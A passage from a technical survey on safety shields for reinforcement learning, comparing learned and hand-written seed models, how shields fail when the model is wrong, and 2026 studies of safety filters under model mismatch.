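In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without any transitions. While the agent trains, a program arranges the recorded sequences of actions and observations in a tree. It merges two nodes if nothing observed after one contradicts what was observed after the other. The program then computes a shield from the resulting automaton and repeats the process as new data arrive.

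Merging nodes lets the shield block an action in a situation where the agent has never tried it. With little data, however, almost any two nodes look compatible, and the shield can block harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if they share a sufficiently long continuation. They also treat any action without a recorded outcome as safe, so the first shield allows every action. Otherwise, the agent could never try anything new.

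As with a hand-written model, the safety proof applies only if the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. Heck and colleagues note that a shield based on any learned safety model is provably safe only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

Waga and colleagues' method still relies on people to supply the actions, the safety requirement and the shield's observations, although the researchers describe it as needing no prior knowledge of the system. For a racing car, the observations include whether the road ahead curves left or right. The method also assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent and the environment have both moved, so the researchers removed any randomness that the shield couldn't observe.

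The experiments covered seven tasks, with 30 runs each. The dynamic shield led to the fewest training episodes with violations in every task, but the size of the reduction varied. In the car race, the average number of such episodes fell from 180 to about 41. On a 5-by-5 grid with another moving robot, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. On the same grid, a method that learns an MDP without merging observations had 7,322, more than an agent without a shield.

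The final controllers on the grid were also worse with the dynamic shield, and 73% of their episodes were safe, compared with 80% without it. The researchers think merging blocked some useful exploration. In a taxi task, by contrast, the share of safe episodes rose from 57% to 100%.

### Learning a probabilistic model

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar approach for systems with random outcomes. The program merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what follows them, and it turns the observed frequencies into transition probabilities. It computes a new model and shield every 1,000 episodes. In the model used during training, an untried action leaves the state unchanged. For the final shield, the researchers propose treating untried actions as violations instead.

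Tests of the method used 24 grids with pits and slippery tiles. The shield received the type of terrain under the agent and whether each of the four neighbouring tiles had a pit, so it had to learn that moving towards a pit was dangerous but not how to recognise one.

Where the direct route ran past pits, the shield made no difference in the three smallest grids. In the next largest, agents with and without a shield at first fell into pits in almost every test. The shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded ones took about twice as long. In the two largest grids, the unshielded agents still didn't reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. In a second group of grids, the pits were further from the best route, and the shield had almost no effect at any size.

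In a third group, which had walls, the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the grid. In small grids the learned model was larger, partly because different tiles can produce the same observation and the program needs extra states to tell them apart. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety, because the agent must experience some violations to learn what is dangerous.

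### Drawing boxes around known dangers

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) also start by assuming that the whole state space is safe. When the agent reaches an unsafe state, the program splits the surrounding region and encloses the state in a box. It looks for the fewest boxes that cover all known unsafe states without covering too many known safe ones, and merges neighbouring regions that behave alike.

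The program uses this model to train the agent instead of shielding it. If violations become too frequent, the program extracts small parts of the model in which the agent is likely to violate the requirement. The agent practises in simulations of these parts and receives a penalty for each violation, which discourages dangerous actions but never blocks them.

The table shows the safety rate during exploration, averaged over 10 runs. The target was 0.65 for the frozen lake and 0.80 for the other tasks:

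| Task | Real states | States in the learned model | Standard learning | With practice in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 3,200 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Frozen lake | 64 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Grid with continuous positions | Infinite | 41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Mars rover | Infinite | 149 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The method improved safety in every task, but the overall safety rates remained below the targets. It can start from an existing model or earlier records, but Ji and Filieri gave the agent neither, so their experiments don't show how many violations a rough model of the dangers would have prevented.

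### What a seed would have prevented

All four methods rely on people for part of the model:

| Method | What it learns | What people supply besides the requirement and actions | Untried actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranger and colleagues | Cut-offs, probabilities | Variables, possible changes per step, initial traffic density | In the model from the start |
| Waga and colleagues | States, transitions | Simplified observations | Count as safe |
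| Tappler and colleagues | States, transitions, probabilities | Simplified observations | Leave the state unchanged |
| Ji and Filieri | Regions, probabilities | Coordinates, labels for unsafe states, smallest box size | Always available |

Waga and colleagues test dynamic shields on tasks that include the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues. Without a shield, an average of 1,884 training episodes contained a violation. The flows in this version stay within the limits of the original seed model, so the original shield would have prevented all of these violations if each episode began in the winning region. A dynamic shield can't learn to prevent an overflow until one has occurred.

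In Tappler and colleagues' grids, the shield already received the positions of neighbouring pits, so a seed with just one rule, that a move towards a pit can end in it, would have blocked the most obvious mistakes from the first episode onward. It wouldn't have prevented falls caused by slipping sideways, because the shield had no information about which terrain was slippery. A cautious seed could treat every tile as slippery, but the shield might then block the only route to the goal.

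No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a hand-written coarse model with an empty one on the same task while counting violations from the first episode. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues came closest by giving one shield the transition graph and having the other learn it. But their samples came from a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm an agent would have done while collecting them.

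Every shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with the correct graph, and in most environments, having to learn the probabilities added few violations during training. The methods that also had to learn the transitions allowed hundreds or thousands of violations in some tasks. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that knowing which transitions are possible matters more for safety early in training than knowing their exact probabilities.

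## What happens when the seed is wrong

Shields that started with a correct transition graph had few violations early in training, but designers can't be certain that the graph they write down is correct. Errors in a seed differ in what they cost and in the signs they give before an accident:

| Error in the seed | Example | Cost | First sign while the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It allows behaviour that can't occur | The tank's seed assumes an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, but the pump delivers at most 2 | Permissiveness | None, because every real step fits the model |
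| A bound is false or an outcome is missing | The seed assumes at most 2, but the pump can deliver 3 | Safety | The level rises by 3 litres in one second |
| A probability range is false | Experts put the failure rate at 10% or less, but it is 12% | Safety | Too many failures over a large number of trials |
| It omits a variable that matters | The cart brakes badly when its battery is low | Safety | Several weak braking steps in a row |
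| It is out of date | The brakes have worn since the designer measured them | Safety | More failures recently than in older records |

An overly cautious seed, the error in the first row, is usually harmless. In the aircraft task of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, however, wide intervals kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route. Such a seed also never triggers an alarm, so the designer has to check whether the real system ever comes near the assumed limits.

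The case in the second row is more dangerous. With the stronger pump, the shield still allows opening the valve at levels 91 to 93, from which the tank can overflow. Suppose the level rises by 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres each second with equal probability while the valve is open. The probability of an overflow within three seconds is then 1/64 if the valve is opened at 91, 4/64 at 92, and 10/64 (about 16%) at 93.

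### How a shield can switch itself off

In the original construction, a single departure from the model can end the protection. Alshiekh and colleagues count such a departure as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In the tank game, all departures lead to one "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. The shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, and in the paradise state every action does. From then on, a pre-shield lists all actions as allowed and a post-shield passes on whatever the agent chooses.

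Suppose the tank's level rises from 50 to 53 in one second. The tank is half full and in no danger, but the model allows a rise of at most 2 litres, so the shield enters the paradise state. It will now let the agent open the valve even at level 99. The shield has stopped protecting against overflow because of an observation that shows the pump is stronger than the model assumed.

If the model's automaton has no permitted transition for an action in some state, the shield treats taking that action as a departure from the model and allows it. Leaving an action out of the model is therefore safe only if the shield separately blocks every action the model doesn't permit.

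A designer can avoid the permanent lapse when the latest observation is enough to determine the model's state. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield then doesn't need to store the model's earlier states. If the designer also removes the paradise state, the shield can look up level 53 and continue to block opening the valve above 93. Safety is no longer proven, but the shield still prevents most dangerous actions. The lookup fails if the unexpected step takes the system out of the winning region. For example, if the agent opens the valve at 93 and the level jumps to 96 with two seconds still to go, no action is safe according to the model.

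### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), proposed a method in which the lapse is temporary. Justified speculative control uses the two runtime checks described earlier, a model monitor for observed motion and a controller monitor for proposed actions:

1. Check whether the last step fits the model.
2. If it does, let the agent choose among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
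3. If it doesn't, let the agent choose among all actions.
4. Carry out the chosen action, learn from the result and return to step 1.

Fulton and Platzer call the free choice in step 3 speculation. They consider it justified because the model has just proved inaccurate, so there is no longer good reason to trust its restrictions. In the tank example, the agent would get one free choice after the jump from 50 to 53, and the restrictions would return as soon as a step fitted the model again.

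Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if the environment is accurately modelled. The theorem doesn't cover a system whose behaviour departs from the model and then matches it again. For example, a gust may push a car so close to an obstacle that it can no longer stop. The car's next step can then fit the equations of motion even though the car is heading for a crash. In their later paper on µlearning, Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that none of the earlier methods, including this one, gives a formal guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail.

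The experiments used a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. In one of them, a disturbance moved the cars 2 units closer together with probability 5%. After training, Fulton and Platzer tested the learned policy from every starting state in which the car could still avoid a crash. The table shows the outcomes for these 12,848 states after 100,000 training steps:

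| Environment | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbances | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | Ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

Justified speculative control prevented almost all crashes, even with disturbances, but the car fell behind the one in front from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer's figures show that this happened more often than with ordinary learning, although they write the opposite. The difference is partly because a car that has crashed can't also fall behind.

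The disturbances in this test were brief, and the model was correct the rest of the time. The method did much worse in the cruise-control experiment described earlier, where the model could be wrong for a whole episode.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a version in which the agent, while it speculates, tries to get closer to the region that the model describes correctly. The number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 3 to 2 at a disturbance level of 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

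### Backup controllers, stops and wider models

A designer can instead give the agent less freedom after a departure. In the tank example, a backup controller could close the valve as soon as the level rises by 3 litres in one second. This breaks the rule that the valve must hold its position for three seconds, but some extra wear is better than an overflow. If the agent opens the valve at 93, ten of the 64 equally likely sequences of rises lead to an overflow. In nine of them, a rise of 3 litres occurs at least one second before the overflow, so the backup controller can prevent it. The exception is a rise of 2, then 2, then 3, where the first sign of the error is the rise that causes the overflow. The backup controller therefore reduces the probability of an overflow from 10/64 to 1/64.

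Keeping the valve closed is safe only for a while, because water may keep flowing out. From level 98, the tank can't run dry for at least 97 seconds, which may be long enough for someone to intervene. Some systems have no comparable option; an aircraft, for example, can't stop in the air. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that frequent unnecessary stopping doesn't resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness, and recommends that tests report false alarms and successful recoveries.

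The survey also warns that a safety filter can fail together with the controller it supervises if both use the same faulty camera images or map. A backup controller can have this problem too. Sahin and colleagues train a recovery policy that takes over their vehicle when the filter finds no acceptable action. The policy uses the same learned representation of the vehicle's surroundings as the filter, so an error there could affect both.

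A third response is to widen the model, here to allow an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, and compute a new shield. But the new shield may come too late. If the agent opened the valve at 91 and the level has jumped to 94, the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and the level can reach 100. With two seconds left, the wider model's winning region ends at 93, so no action is safe. The designer also doesn't know how far to widen the bound, because a rise of 3 litres proves that the old maximum was wrong but the true one could be 4.

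It is therefore better to start with a wide model, if the shield remains usable. *Towards Responsible AI* describes driving experiments with such a model, which was conservative and matched the simulator most of the time. The thesis reports that this was enough to enforce the safety requirement, but designers have to tune such a model for each application.

Designers must also ensure that harmless deviations don't switch off the protection. In the highway experiments by Prebet and colleagues, the simulator occasionally produced speeds slightly outside the specified range. Each of these would have deactivated the version of the shield based on justified speculative control, even with the weaker check described earlier, so the researchers also had to change the speed limits in that check.

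### How small errors in probabilities add up

A probabilistic shield can be wrong even if its transition graph is correct. The usual measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If an action's failure probability is 0.020 in the seed and 0.021 in reality, the total variation distance is 0.001.

Suppose this distance is at most $\eta$ for every state and action. Fix a policy, and let $V_h(s)$ be the probability of staying safe for $h$ steps from $s$ in the model and $V'_h(s)$ the same probability in reality. Both models agree on which states are unsafe, so $V_0=V'_0$. If the policy takes an action whose next-state distribution is $P$ in the model and $P'$ in reality, then

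$$V_h(s)-V'_h(s)=\sum_{s'}\big(P(s')-P'(s')\big)V_{h-1}(s')+\sum_{s'}P'(s')\big(V_{h-1}(s')-V'_{h-1}(s')\big).$$

The first sum is at most $\eta$ because the values $V_{h-1}(s')$ lie between 0 and 1. The second is an average of the errors for $h-1$ steps. Each step therefore adds at most $\eta$, and by induction

$$|V_h(s)-V'_h(s)|\leq h\eta.$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and 100 steps, the real probability of staying safe is at most 0.1 lower than the model predicts. This bound is close to the true worst case. If an action never fails in the model but fails with probability 0.001 in reality, an agent that takes it 100 times fails at least once with probability $1-0.999^{100}=0.095$. A term of the same form, $T\eta$ for $T$ steps, appears in the theorem by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues on how much reward a shield from a learned model can lose.

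The same argument works for interval models. If every real distribution is within $\eta$ of one that fits the intervals, the guaranteed safety falls by at most $h\eta$. For the robot on the wet ramp, suppose the experts' upper bound for a failure is 0.10 but the true rate is 0.12. If the robot advances five times, the loss is at most $5 \times 0.02 = 0.1$. The actual loss is about 0.06, because the probability of completing all five steps falls from $0.90^5=0.590$ to $0.88^5=0.528$.

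A seed must therefore be very accurate. If a shield looks 100 steps ahead and permits a risk of 5%, an error of 0.0005 per step can double the risk. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a failure is below 0.0005, the designer would need about 6,000 trials without a failure for each action in each state. Over 1,000 steps, an error of 0.001 per step makes the bound useless, because $h\eta$ is then 1.

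Often the loss is much smaller, because only the steps where the model is wrong add to it. If the seed is wrong by 0.001 about a single doorway and the robot passes through it twice, the loss is at most 0.002. But, as with averaged risks, the agent may learn to seek out the places where the model is wrong, such as a shortcut whose danger the seed understates.

### How a false expert range survives the data

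Data should eventually correct a false probability, but a confident expert can delay this for a long time. With the linearly updating intervals described earlier, the expert's range counts as a number of imaginary observations, called its strength. Suppose the expert's upper bound for a failure is 0.10, and the robot then fails 12 times in 100 trials. The new upper bound is

$$\frac{5\times0.10+12}{5+100}=0.119\quad\text{for a strength of 5, and}\quad\frac{1000\times0.10+12}{1000+100}=0.102\quad\text{for a strength of 1,000.}$$

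Switching to the minimum strength when the data conflict with the range doesn't help if the expert has also set the minimum at 1,000.

The delay does more damage when the expert is badly wrong. Suppose the action fails 30% of the time, and the shield blocks it once the upper bound exceeds 0.15. With a strength of 5, this typically takes two trials. With a strength of 1,000, it takes about 333 trials, of which about 100 fail.

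Keeping only the part of a confidence interval that lies within the expert's range can also hide the error. For example, an expert might give a range of 0.02 to 0.10 when the true failure rate is 0.12. After 12 failures in 100 trials, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.064 to 0.200, so the overlap is 0.064 to 0.10. The overlap looks more precise because it is narrower than either range, but it doesn't contain the true rate. If 12% of trials continue to fail, the two ranges stop overlapping only after roughly 1,000 trials. A program should then report the conflict rather than silently choose one range.

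The first 100 trials aren't enough to show that the expert is wrong. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, the robot would still have about a 30% chance of failing 12 or more times in 100 trials.

### Detecting a wrong model

A model monitor checks one step at a time, so it can detect a transition that the model rules out, but not a wrong probability. A single failure looks the same whether its probability is 2%, as the model assumes, or 10%. Detecting the error requires a statistical test over many steps.

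Suppose the robot has failed in 200 of 10,000 trials when worn wheels raise its failure rate from 2% to 10%. After another 100 trials with 10 failures, the overall rate is still only 2.1%. But the change is clear from the last 100 trials alone, because at the old rate, 10 or more failures in 100 trials would occur less than once in 20,000 times. If the program repeats this test throughout the run, it has to account for the added chances of a false alarm.

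Tests can also reveal an omitted variable. In the cart example, a model that omits battery charge treats weak braking steps as independent, although a low charge weakens every step of a stop. The model's overall rate of weak steps is correct, so counting them won't reveal the error, but a designer could find it in a few dozen harmless stops by checking whether one weak step makes the next more likely.

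*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that becomes gradually more cautious as its model's prediction errors grow. The model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The filter compares these predictions with what it later infers from observations, and uses the errors to set the size of a region around its current estimate of the state. It then judges safety by the worst state in this region, so it rarely interferes when the model predicts well and the region is small.

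All of these methods need evidence of the error before it causes an accident. The tank's pump is likely to provide that evidence, because it is equally strong at every level. If the level is between 1 and 90 for 99% of the time the valve is open, and strong inflows are equally likely at any time, the first rise of 3 litres will probably happen at a level where it does no harm.

A ledge can collapse under a robot without warning. Suppose it collapses with probability 0.001 each time the robot crosses it, and the seed omits this possibility. The robot has a 37% chance of crossing 1,000 times without incident, and every safe crossing confirms the model. The fall is the first observation that contradicts it. By then a backup controller can't help, and a statistical test would have had no earlier collapses to count. The only protection is to include the collapse in the seed, even though nobody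 has seen it happen.

### Filters tested with the wrong model

Several studies from 2026 tested safety filters on systems chosen to differ from the filter's model. They all concern continuous motion, and most of the filters use neural networks. No recent study seems to have removed transitions from a hand-written transition graph and measured how often the resulting shield failed.

*ConDR* (2026) tested how much error a safety margin can absorb. Its filter keeps an evader away from a pursuer, using a neural network trained to describe a cautious safe region. The researchers trained versions with margins $\epsilon$ of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, then made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the model, each by a fraction $M$. Each version kept its original collision rate until $M$ was about as large as $\epsilon$, and did worse beyond that. The version without a margin started to fail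 almost as soon as $M$ rose above 0. Larger margins made the filter less permissive, as the overlap between the learned safe region and the true one shrank roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$.

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), a filter coped well with a moderate error. The researchers had trained it for a friction coefficient of 1.0 and then made the ground more slippery without telling either the filter or the planner that proposed the actions. They used 16 obstacle layouts and a speed of 4 m/s:

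| True friction | Unsafe layouts without / with filter | Goals reached without / with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 11 |

With only 16 layouts, even the larger difference in safety isn't statistically significant ($p=0.07$). The filter also had to relax its safety condition more often, in 1.4% and 1.0% of steps compared with 0.16% at the correct friction. A designer could monitor this rate as another sign that the model is wrong.

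Walking robots are harder to protect because a fall often begins several steps before it happens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) warn that after large changes, a wrong model can make a shield intervene at the wrong times or miss an imminent fall. They instead use simulated experience to train several neural networks to predict whether the robot will stay upright over a chosen number of steps, and give more weight to the pessimistic ones. This reduced serious failures in simulated four-legged robots under disturbances and on rougher terrain. Predicting further ahead caught more delayed failures but could make the shield too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. The method offers no formal guarantee.

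Sahin and colleagues found much less tolerance for error in a simulated vehicle near the limit of its grip. The controller was designed to drive too fast for the track, so the vehicle depended on the filter to stay within the boundaries. The filter worked as long as the friction coefficient it received was within about 0.10 of the true value. With an error of 0.20, the violation rate rose to between 40% and 43%, and with an error of 0.30 it was about 90%.

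The filter failed both when it assumed too much grip and when it assumed too little. The rule that cautious assumptions only make a shield more restrictive doesn't cover the second case. A model with a single lower friction value predicts different behaviour from the real vehicle's, not a wider range that includes it, so a steering correction calculated for a slippery road can turn the vehicle too sharply on a dry one. A cautious seed would have to cover the whole range of friction values that the vehicle might encounter, including the highest.
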